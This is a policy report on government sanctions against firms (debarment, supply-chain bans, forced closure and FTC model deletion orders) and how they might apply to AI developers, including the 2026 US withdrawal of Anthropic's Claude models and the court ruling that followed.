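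Excluding Pfizer would have stopped Medicare and Medicaid from paying for any of its medicines, including some that patients could not get from anyone else. The statute left little choice after a conviction, so prosecutors avoided this result by convicting a shell company, which was excluded instead. A discretionary penalty might have done more, because an official could have limited the exclusion to certain products or required Pfizer to license them to another manufacturer.

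### When does the threat deter?

Auriol and Søreide (2017) show in *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* that the problem is more general, citing an OECD count in which only two of 427 foreign bribery cases led to debarment. They also describe how a Norwegian appeals court declined to hold the engineering firm Norconsult criminally liable for bribery in Tanzania, partly because a conviction would have exposed the firm to debarment in Norway on top of a World Bank ban.

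They model whether debarment would deter bribery if governments did enforce it. A fixed number of companies, N, compete for a series of public contracts. For each contract, an official chooses between an open tender and a direct deal with one company, and may take a bribe to choose the direct deal. For a contract of size Q, a company expects a profit of Q/2 from a direct deal but only Q/(N(N+1)) from a tender, because it may lose and its rivals push down the price. It expects a sixth of Q from a tender with one rival and less than a hundredth with nine.

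A company that gives up bribery loses some profit now but keeps its right to bid later. Debarment therefore works only if the company cares enough about later contracts. The model measures this with δ (delta), the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round, and finds that debarment deters bribery when

δ ≥ [N(N+1) − 2] / [N(N+1) − 2 + d(2ν + (N+1)ΔQ)]

Here d is the chance that the authorities catch a bribe, and ν is the chance that the official knows a tender would be better, which is the case in which a bribe does harm. ΔQ is the size of the company's other public business relative to the business open to bribery. If d is 0.2, ν is 0.5 and ΔQ is 1, the threshold is about 0.83 with two companies in the market and about 0.98 with ten. At 0.98, a company would have to value next year's profits almost as highly as this year's.

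In a crowded market, companies earn so little from honest bidding that losing the right to bid is a weak threat. The threat is stronger when there are only a few companies, but then losing one also does the government the most harm. Auriol and Søreide give the example of Brazil, where procurement rules called for debarring all the construction companies in the cartel that supplied the state oil company Petrobras. The government needed so much construction work that it had to consider exemptions. Large AI developers also have few close rivals, so an official considering debarment would face the same choice between enforcing a ban and granting an exemption.

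Auriol and Søreide assume in their model that agencies recognise a debarred company if it returns under another name. If a new company replaces each one that leaves, the number of bidders never falls and debarment usually has no effect on bribery. For cartels, they suggest debarring only the ringleader or the member that won the rigged contract, which would leave the government with other bidders. They would also give the decision to competition authorities, because the purchasing agency may be corrupt or too dependent on the supplier.

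Debarment seriously damages companies that depend on government work. Szerman (2023), in *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment in Public Procurement*, studied Brazilian firms after the country introduced stricter penalties for corruption. The study compared changes at debarred firms with changes at similar firms that stayed eligible, a method described in Szerman's 2022 draft. Debarred firms cut many jobs and became more likely to leave the formal economy, and their workers' annual earnings fell. The main cause was the loss of government contracts. An AI developer that sells mostly to private customers would lose much less from debarment.

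### Kaspersky

Debarment does not remove products that customers already own. The US government therefore has separate supply chain powers to keep particular products or suppliers out of its systems, which the Pentagon invoked against Anthropic in 2026. It also has supply chain powers that reach private users.

Kaspersky is a Russian maker of antivirus software, which needs deep access to the computers it protects. American officials feared that the Russian government could use this access for spying or sabotage, which Kaspersky denied. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and told them to start removing the products after 90 days. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the company from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States.

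The 2024 order required Kaspersky to stop signing up new customers on July 20 and stop sending updates on September 29, about 100 days after the announcement. Customers could legally keep the software, but antivirus software without updates soon fails to recognise new threats, so most customers had good reason to switch before September 29.

Kaspersky complied and closed its American business. It arranged to move about a million customers to UltraAV, a product from the American company Pango, at no extra cost for the rest of their subscriptions. In September, Kaspersky's software on many Windows computers removed itself and installed UltraAV automatically. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some missed the emails or did not realise what would happen, and thought they had a virus. The transfer prevented a gap in protection, but it also showed the kind of control over people's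 computers that had worried American officials.

### Huawei and ZTE

Replacing equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in American phone networks has been much slower. Most of the affected carriers were small and rural, and had bought the equipment because it was cheap. When the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, it issued a temporary licence to let these carriers maintain their networks, then renewed it repeatedly until August 2020.

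In March 2020 Congress created a programme to pay smaller carriers for removing and replacing the equipment, and later that year gave it $1.9 billion. Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the networks, accepted $4.98 billion as reasonable but could pay only about 40% of it. Each carrier had a year from its first payment to finish. Many ran short of money, equipment or tower crews, and the FCC repeatedly granted six-month extensions. In 2024 its chair warned Congress that some carriers might have to shut down their networks or leave the programme. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion that December.

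Britain gave its carriers more time. In July 2020 the government told them to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion.

Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung all sold alternatives, but a carrier had to keep the old network running while it built the new one, tower by tower. During those years, the security risk that justified the order remained.

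### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not sell by January 19, 2025, app stores and hosting companies that continued to support TikTok would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was around $850 billion. The penalties applied to companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle, against which the American government could easily enforce them.

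The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17. TikTok shut down in the United States late the next day and came back about 14 hours later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to enforce the ban. Apple and Google waited until February 13 to restore the app to their stores, after the Attorney General assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if ByteDance had made real progress towards a sale, including binding agreements. Trump instead signed a series of orders telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, a year late. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. It also licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which critics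 say conflicts with the law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm.

### Why only one deadline held

| | Kaspersky | Huawei and ZTE in the US | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days for new sales, about 100 days for updates | One year from a carrier's first payment | 270 days |
| Substitute | Many rival products, and one installed automatically | Available, but slow to install | Other video apps, but creators could not take their audiences with them |
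| Who paid | Kaspersky, which lost its American business | Taxpayers, with carriers covering the shortfall for years | The buyers, who paid ByteDance for control |
| Did the deadline hold? | Yes | No, the FCC extended it repeatedly | No, the president did not enforce it for a year |

Longer notice did not make these deadlines more likely to hold. TikTok had almost three times as long as Kaspersky, and ByteDance spent much of it challenging the law in court. Kaspersky's customers could switch within minutes and had little reason to campaign for a Russian antivirus company. TikTok's users could also have found other videos to watch, but they liked the app, and many people earned a living on it. Trump had come to see it as useful for reaching young voters. The carriers mostly accepted that they had to remove the Chinese equipment, and wanted the money to replace it.

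An order against an AI model that runs on the developer's servers could work much as the Kaspersky order did. The developer can stop the service on a set date and redirect requests to another model. Customers would need clear warning and a chance to refuse the replacement, since an unfamiliar model could do more harm in a hospital than an unfamiliar antivirus program on a home computer. Cutting off updates would do much less against an open-weight model, but a government could follow the TikTok law and penalise the cloud companies and download sites that carry the model, which would at least make new copies harder to get.

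## Does know-how survive closure, and can a model be destroyed by order?

Much of a closed firm's know-how survives, because its staff find other jobs and its patents go to new owners. Abilities that depended on its teams working together are harder to recover. An AI model survives closure more easily, since a copy of its weights works as well as the original. Since 2019, US regulators have ordered companies to destroy models. An outsider can check that a company has stopped offering a model, but nobody can yet confirm that every copy is gone.

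### What bankruptcy costs workers

Nobody followed Arthur Andersen's employees individually after it collapsed, but *Employee Costs of Corporate Bankruptcy* (Graham, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used Census Bureau records to track about 234,000 workers from 130 large American companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1992 and 2005. The study followed them for up to six years, including those who changed employer, and compared their earnings with those of workers at similar companies in the same industry and county. A year after the bankruptcy, the average worker earned 13% less than before it. The losses from the year of the bankruptcy to six years afterwards had a present value of 87% of a year's pay, after allowing for unemployment benefits.

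Workers lost more if they left their industry or lived where few other employers needed their skills. Staff of smaller companies also lost more, and in a separate sample of private companies the losses were about three times as large. Workers would probably lose more than these averages in a forced closure, because nearly all the companies studied were trying to reorganise and many of their workers stayed.

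Skilled staff are often the first to leave. Graham and colleagues cite Swedish research by Baghai, Silva, Thell and Vig, which found that firms in financial distress lose their most skilled employees. The engineers who know where an AI developer's weights are may therefore have left before an authority can close the company.

### What teams lose

*Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2024) studies American inventors between 1980 and 2015. Patents show who worked with whom and for which employer, and later citations give a rough measure of how useful the work was. In the ten years after their employer's bankruptcy, inventors were 3% to 4% less productive on average than in the ten years before it. The drop was largest in the first three years.

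The average loss is small, but people who worked in teams lost more. Inventors who had shared every patent with a colleague at the bankrupt firm saw their patent output fall by 6% more than inventors who had shared none, and their citations per patent by 10% more. Two years after the bankruptcy, they were also 12 percentage points less likely to be active as inventors. The team inventors had been the more productive group before the bankruptcy, and the result also held among the top tenth of inventors, which is evidence against the explanation that weak inventors had been relying on strong colleagues.

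Baghai and colleagues attribute the difference to team-specific human capital, meaning shared knowledge of how to communicate, coordinate and solve problems with particular people. A chip designer may know which colleague to ask about overheating and how far to trust the answer. At a new employer, the designer still understands chips but has to learn whom to ask and how far to trust them.

Teams can keep some of this knowledge by moving together. The losses were smaller when another industrial company bought the bankrupt firm, and team inventors did particularly badly after liquidation. In states that enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival, former teammates were less likely to end up at the same firm and their output fell further.

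California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so rivals could hire whole teams from a developer that closed there. That would be welcome if the developer had run out of money, but if an authority had closed it to stop a dangerous line of research, the team might continue that research elsewhere.

### What rivals can still learn

Rivals can still read a firm's patents after it is gone, but they use them less. Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, studied 57 makers of hard disk drives with 5,179 patents between them. Forty left the industry between 1977 and 1997, not counting any that another company acquired. Before these firms left, other companies cited their patents about as often as the survivors' patents, so their technology was probably not much worse. After a firm left, citations to its average patent fell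 by about 9%.

Hoetker and Agarwal argue that a patent describes an invention but leaves out much of the knowledge behind it, such as how specialists worked together or how the firm chose what to try next. Individual inventors take some of this knowledge with them, but no single person fully understands a large team's routines. While the firm is operating, outsiders can work out part of what is missing by watching which ideas it develops, drops or turns into products. After it closes, the patents stay the same, but outsiders no longer have a working example to consult.

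The fall in citations was larger for older firms, for inventions that built on the firm's own earlier work, and for patents with many inventors. Each extra inventor raised a patent's expected citations by 3.4% while the firm was active but lowered them by 1.6% after it left, even though a larger team gave rivals more people to hire. Rivals might also stop citing a patent because its owner is no longer around to sue them, or because they take the firm's failure as a sign that its technology is obsolete, but neither reason explains these patterns very well.

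Hoetker and Agarwal also expected a larger fall in citations for patents that combined many technologies, but did not find one. Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add some of them.

Former employees can also take know-how into companies they start. Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004) found in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* that start-ups founded by former employees of disk-drive firms inherited knowledge from those firms.

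### Who gets the patents

Bankrupt companies often have to sell their best technology. *Bankrupt Innovative Firms* (Ma, Tong and Wang, 2021) examined American public companies with patents that filed under chapter 11 between 1981 and 2012. On average, these companies sold 18% of their patents during the reorganisation, usually within six months of filing for bankruptcy. Patents among the 25% closest to a company's core expertise were 30% more likely to be sold than the average patent.

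Healthy companies, by contrast, tend to sell patents that matter less to them. Ma and colleagues trace the difference to secured creditors, who had often lent money against the core patents and wanted it back quickly. Companies with relatively little secured debt were less likely to sell their core patents than their other patents.

The buyers seem to have used the patents poorly. Citations to the patents were rising before the sale and fell sharply afterwards. Some buyers were patent trolls, companies that acquire patents mainly to sue people who use the technology.

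A lender with a claim on an AI developer's weights would have the same reason to want a quick sale. But a buyer would need the old team much less than the buyer of a patent does, because the model runs without the team. The team's knowledge matters more for improving and repairing the model and for recognising situations where it fails. A sale in liquidation could therefore leave a buyer with a working model and nobody who understands its faults.

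### The tobacco archives

An authority can also preserve knowledge through the terms of a closure. The 1998 tobacco settlement, which closed the industry's joint organisations, required the cigarette makers to publish internal documents they had handed over in lawsuits. They had to keep the documents online at their own expense until 2010, and a federal court later extended the requirement to 2021. The University of California, San Francisco now maintains a public collection of more than 14 million tobacco industry documents. Historians and health researchers have used them to establish what the companies knew about smoking and when.

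These archives preserve evidence of what the industry did, but nobody could rebuild a cigarette company's research department from them. The equivalent for an AI developer would be its training records, safety tests, incident reports and internal messages about known faults. An authority could require the developer to hand these over before its staff left, and could publish many of them without releasing the weights.

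### Orders to destroy a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has issued or obtained most of the known deletion orders. Its first was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz app. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it, and to name everyone it had shared the material with.

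Cambridge Analytica had shut down in May 2018, and according to the FTC, it did not oppose the agency's request for judgment. The FTC had already reached settlements with the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, that required them, too, to destroy the data and algorithms. This mattered because Nix and Kogan could still have used the material after the company closed.

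In 2021 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company had used some of them to develop face recognition without proper consent. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covered any model that Everalbum had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users, as well as face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a person's face.

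The next order concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children run by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. A court approved the order in March 2022, according to the FTC. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the main terms, which closely follow those of the Everalbum order.

These three cases were about how companies had obtained data, whereas the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was about how the company had used a model. Rite Aid's face recognition system was meant to spot shoplifters, but the FTC alleged that it wrongly flagged innocent customers. According to the FTC, the agency filed the case in December 2023 and a court entered the agreed order in February 2024. The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years and, according to the FTC,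 required it to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. HIPAA Journal gives the deadlines.

| Company | What it had to destroy | Deadline | How it had to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Data from the app, and any algorithms or other work derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect | A sworn statement within 30 days, and a list of recipients |
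| Everalbum (2021) | Photos of users who had closed their accounts; face embeddings made without consent; models developed with users' biometric data | 30 days for the photos, 90 days for the rest | Sworn statements, and a compliance report after a year |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Children's data collected without parental consent, and models developed with it | 90 days for the models | A sworn statement |
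| Rite Aid (2023) | Customers' images, and algorithms developed from them | 45 days for the images | It had to identify third parties that received images and instruct them to delete, within 60 days |

A false sworn statement is perjury, so the person who signs it risks prosecution. The Everalbum order also let the FTC demand records and further reports on ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed, and pose as a customer. It did not require an independent expert to inspect the company's computers before or after the deletion.

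Everalbum's later history shows how little a deletion order may affect a company's know-how. The company, which changed its name to Paravision in September 2021, told the FTC in its compliance report that it had confirmed the deletions on time and was selling face recognition to businesses and governments. It said it had trained this technology only on public datasets, images of consenting employees and images bought from contractors outside the United States and Europe. It also described it as among the highest ranked in the world.

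The ranking comes from the company itself, but if the rest of the report is accurate, the order did what the FTC wanted. The company gave up the models it had built with users' photos and had to get its data elsewhere. It kept its staff, customers and ability to build face recognition. An order meant to end a dangerous capability would need to do more, for example by banning the company from developing similar models.

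Deletion orders became more common for a time. CyberScoop reported in 2023 that they had increased over the previous year, and that experts considered them effective because they significantly harm a company's business model. One required an education technology company to delete models built on students' data. Another required Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*. In 2024 the FTC required the antivirus company Avast to delete products and algorithms that a subsidiary had derived from customers' browsing data.

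The FTC now seems less keen on ordering deletion. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing company, as an undue burden on AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). That order restricted a service for generating customer reviews and did not require deletion, but the same reasoning could apply to orders that do. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions are viewed as "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available.

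### What deletion cannot reach

All these orders applied to fairly specialised systems. A large general-purpose model has many more users and usually exists in more places, which creates several problems for a deletion order.

Backups are the simplest obstacle to destroying a model by order. A developer may keep copies of the weights in several data centres, along with checkpoints, which are versions saved at intervals during training. An order can cover all of them only if the developer has kept track of where they are. Deleting the final version achieves little if the developer can resume training from a checkpoint saved the week before.

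Customers may also have fine-tuned versions, made by training the model further on their own data. The developer can delete those that run on its own servers, but if a customer has downloaded the weights, somebody has to find the customer and make it cooperate. The Everalbum order bound the company's successors and anyone who knew of the order and was acting together with the company. Those terms probably wouldn't cover an independent customer.

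Another model can also learn from the original's answers, a process called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The project cost less than $600. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but anyone can still download the examples and train on them. Deleting a model's weights therefore doesn't affect models that have already learned from it, although distillation rarely copies everything, and Alpaca was much less capable than the best models of its time.

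Deletion is least useful once the public has the weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* warns of this problem and recommends precautions that matter most before release, including protecting the weights, releasing a model in stages, and structured access, which lets people use a model without receiving a copy.

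Even if a developer destroyed every copy of a model, its staff would still know how to train another. They would need data, chips and money, and the disk-drive and inventor studies suggest they would work less well if scattered among different employers. For a very large model, the cost of training is probably a bigger obstacle than the loss of know-how. That cost falls as chips and training methods improve.

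### Checking that a model is gone

Suppose a court orders Larkfield, the fictional developer whose model drafts discharge letters for 400 hospitals, to delete the model by June 30. On July 1, an inspector can easily confirm that the public service no longer accepts requests.

Finding out whether Larkfield is selling the same model under a new name takes more work. Before the deadline, the inspector could record the old model's answers to a few thousand unusual questions, ideally with the probability it gave to each word. If the "new" model's answers matched closely, that would be strong evidence that it was the old one. However, further training would weaken the match, and the inspector could not test a private service without knowing it existed.

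Storage records can show where Larkfield kept the weights and who downloaded them. The inspector can also compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and search Larkfield's disks for exact copies. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different hash, so this search is more likely to find copies left through carelessness than copies someone meant to hide. It also covers only the disks that Larkfield or its cloud provider discloses, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

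Encryption can make deletion easier to check if the developer plans for it. Larkfield could store the weights only in encrypted form and keep the key in a secure device. Destroying the key would make all the encrypted copies useless, including forgotten backups. The inspector could watch the key being destroyed, but would still have to trust that nobody had saved an unencrypted copy while the model was running.

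Computing use provides another check. Serving 400 hospitals takes a lot of chips, and a cloud provider would notice if Larkfield kept renting them after June 30, though it might not know whether they were running the same model or a different one. But many large models can run on a single server with eight AI chips if they have only a few users, and that server would be very hard to pick out in a data centre with thousands of others.

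With today's methods, an inspector could be fairly sure that Larkfield had stopped serving the model to the public at scale, but could not rule out a hidden copy. The best protection against one may be Larkfield's own staff, especially if the court makes several named engineers sign the sworn statement and protects anyone who reports a breach. A secret is harder to keep when many employees know it, but that does not help if a single engineer secretly keeps a copy on a portable drive.

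### Delete the weights or keep them?

The case for deletion is clearest when keeping the model would continue the original wrong. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a company that kept a model built on children's records might also be keeping some of those records. Deletion also stops the company from profiting later from data it should never have had.

Security is another reason to delete a model. Nobody can steal weights that no longer exist, while a stored model gives its owner a reason to lobby for its return. A more sympathetic future government could easily put a dangerous model back into service, but once every copy is gone, someone would have to pay to train it again.

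However, if the weights were kept in custody and nobody could run the model without permission, a successful appeal would not come too late, as Arthur Andersen's did. Custody would also protect people the model had harmed. A patient suing over one of Larkfield's discharge letters might need an expert to run the model and show that it often made the same error.

The FTC's orders already allow destruction to be delayed. Everalbum could keep material that it needed to preserve as evidence, as long as it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. It had 30 days after the legal obligation ended to swear that it had destroyed the material. If Britain's data protection regulator held some of Cambridge Analytica's data, the order gave the company ten days to delete it after getting it back.

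Researchers would benefit from custody too. The tobacco archives let people investigate the industry long after the lawsuits had ended, and a stored model would let researchers test explanations of what had gone wrong. An authority might also need the original to recognise copies. If a suspicious model appeared two years after Larkfield's closure, an inspector with the old weights could compare the two models directly. Without the weights, the inspector would have only the old model's recorded answers.

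Deleting a model's weights removes the risk of theft if only the developer ever had them. If thousands of people have already downloaded them, destroying the official copy does almost nothing for security and deprives investigators of a reliable original.

The developer should not be the only custodian, because it could run the model in secret. Some developers have promised to keep the weights of models they retire, but they remain free to use those weights. A court could instead have the weights encrypted and split the key among itself, a regulator and an independent laboratory, so that none of them could decrypt the weights alone. Storing a terabyte or two costs very little, but guarding it properly would cost much more, and the court would have to decide who pays if the developer no longer exists.

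For most models, the better order would require immediate withdrawal, then custody until appeals and lawsuits end, then deletion unless a court finds a specific reason to wait. The court should set the date for the deletion decision at the start, because custody tends to continue by default. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries agreed to keep the remaining known virus at two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Member states have been postponing its destruction since the 1990s. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a storeroom near Washington found six more vials that had sat there unrecorded for decades.

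## What happened when the US government ordered Claude models withdrawn in 2026?

In 2026 the US government twice forced the withdrawal of Claude models, which are made by Anthropic. In February it told federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon took about seven months to finish phasing it out, and courts have issued two conflicting rulings in the case. In June an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer within a day. The government lifted that order 18 days later. Anthropic kept the models' weights and stayed in business in both cases.

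### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, mostly through other contractors' platforms. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

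Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command should decide what the military does, and that no supplier should have a veto. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance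 law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Hegseth also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential to the military. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

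### From a social media post to a removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed six months for the Pentagon and other agencies that needed longer. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

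That last instruction went much further than ordinary debarment, which leaves a company free to sell to private customers. Read literally, it would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer's marketing department from using Claude. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it.

The formal findings came on March 3, under two different laws. One was section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other was section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives the heads of all federal agencies a similar power. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a court's summary of this second finding. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.)

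On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, or by early September. The order also required officials to write the ban into current and future contracts.

The reasons were in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. He also warned that a model is too opaque for anyone to be sure what it contains. He complained about Anthropic's statements to the press and said that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude in an operation. Yet on March 4, the day after the finding, he wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

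### How civilian agencies and contractors responded

Many civilian agencies moved to drop Claude without waiting for the six months to end. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders.

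Other agencies were more tentative. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until it received further guidance. The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable Claude and asked employees to work out what depended on it, much as the British government had to do with Carillion's contracts. Anthropic later accepted that there was no evidence the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board or the National Endowment for the Arts had carried out the order.

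It is unclear how much work this disrupted. An agency whose staff used Claude to draft emails could block it in an afternoon with little disruption, so a quick shutdown may just mean that the agency didn't depend on the model.

Contractors had a harder time because they did not know how far the ban reached. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and did not know what to do about products made with help from Anthropic's models.

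Anthropic estimated for a lawsuit that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Nobody could test this estimate because Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco suspended the measures on March 26.

In April the government was in talks with Anthropic again, this time over Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Lin's order cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, whose supply chain finding against Anthropic under the 2018 act was still in force.

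### Replacing Claude during a war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after the announcements. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the US military confirmed it was using AI in the conflict and said that people made the final decisions. Claude reportedly remained part of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence data. Hegseth's announcement had allowed for this by requiring Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

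The military was therefore fighting a war with help from a product that its own leadership had declared a security risk, a contradiction Anthropic used in court. The government can reasonably answer that suddenly removing a tool soldiers rely on can be more dangerous than keeping it for a few months. American phone companies kept running Huawei equipment for years for much the same reason. But this answer is less convincing if Pentagon officials really expected Anthropic to disable Claude in the middle of an operation, because relying on it would then be most dangerous during a war.

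On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline, which passed about nine days earlier.

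In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The Spanish version, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), describes how the department had to move its intelligence analysis on Maven to other models.

The main replacements were OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Michael, who had led the dispute with Anthropic and was hardly neutral, said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Another official, who spoke to Vincent anonymously, pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which couldn't run agents or connect to an email inbox, so the comparison is not really about the models.

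Changing the model inside a system like Maven is fairly quick. Maven holds the data, maps and user accounts, and sends requests to a language model. Once another model has passed security tests, engineers can send the requests to it instead, without rebuilding the rest of the system.

The people take longer to adjust. An analyst who has used Claude for a year knows how to word a request and which answers to check twice. A new model makes different mistakes, and the analyst has to learn what they are by using it. Units also have to rewrite their instructions and training courses. Inventors who lost their teammates in a bankruptcy had a similar problem.

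The Pentagon also had a large budget and several rival developers that wanted its business, advantages that many customers would lack. Even so, Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon now plans to use several.

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. The challenge to the finding under the 2018 act had to be separate because such challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other suit, over section 3252 and the February 27 announcements, went to Judge Lin. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

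The ruling rested first on the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing a company for what it says on public matters. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without it. Lin readily found that Anthropic had met its burden. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed its press statements among the reasons for distrusting it.

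On the second part, the government argued that it would have reached the same conclusion even if Anthropic had refused the terms in private. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had applied the same two restrictions for two years while the Pentagon cleared it for classified work and praised its product. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public.

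Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by imposing the ban without first giving the company notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. An answer might have mattered, because neither side disputed in court that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. Michael's fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation was therefore mistaken, and the government stopped relying on it, arguing instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

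The statute, Section 3252, was also a problem for the government because it addresses the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks and saw no link between them and a company that argues openly about contract terms. Any software supplier could hide something in an update, so if being difficult to trust were enough to invoke the statute, Lin reasoned, it would place no real limit on the secretary.

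The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available but discussed no alternatives in the record or in the letters to Congress. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but it used Michael's memo instead.

The government had one practical argument for doing more than ending its own contract. Claude mostly reached the Pentagon through other companies, so the department needed a way to keep it out of their products too. Lin answered that ordinary debarment rules already restrict subcontracts, but the exception in those rules for off-the-shelf products might cover Claude. Even then, the Pentagon could have written a ban into its contracts with Palantir and others, and the record contains no explanation of why that would not have been enough.

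Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive and said an injunction would follow. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by lawful means. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

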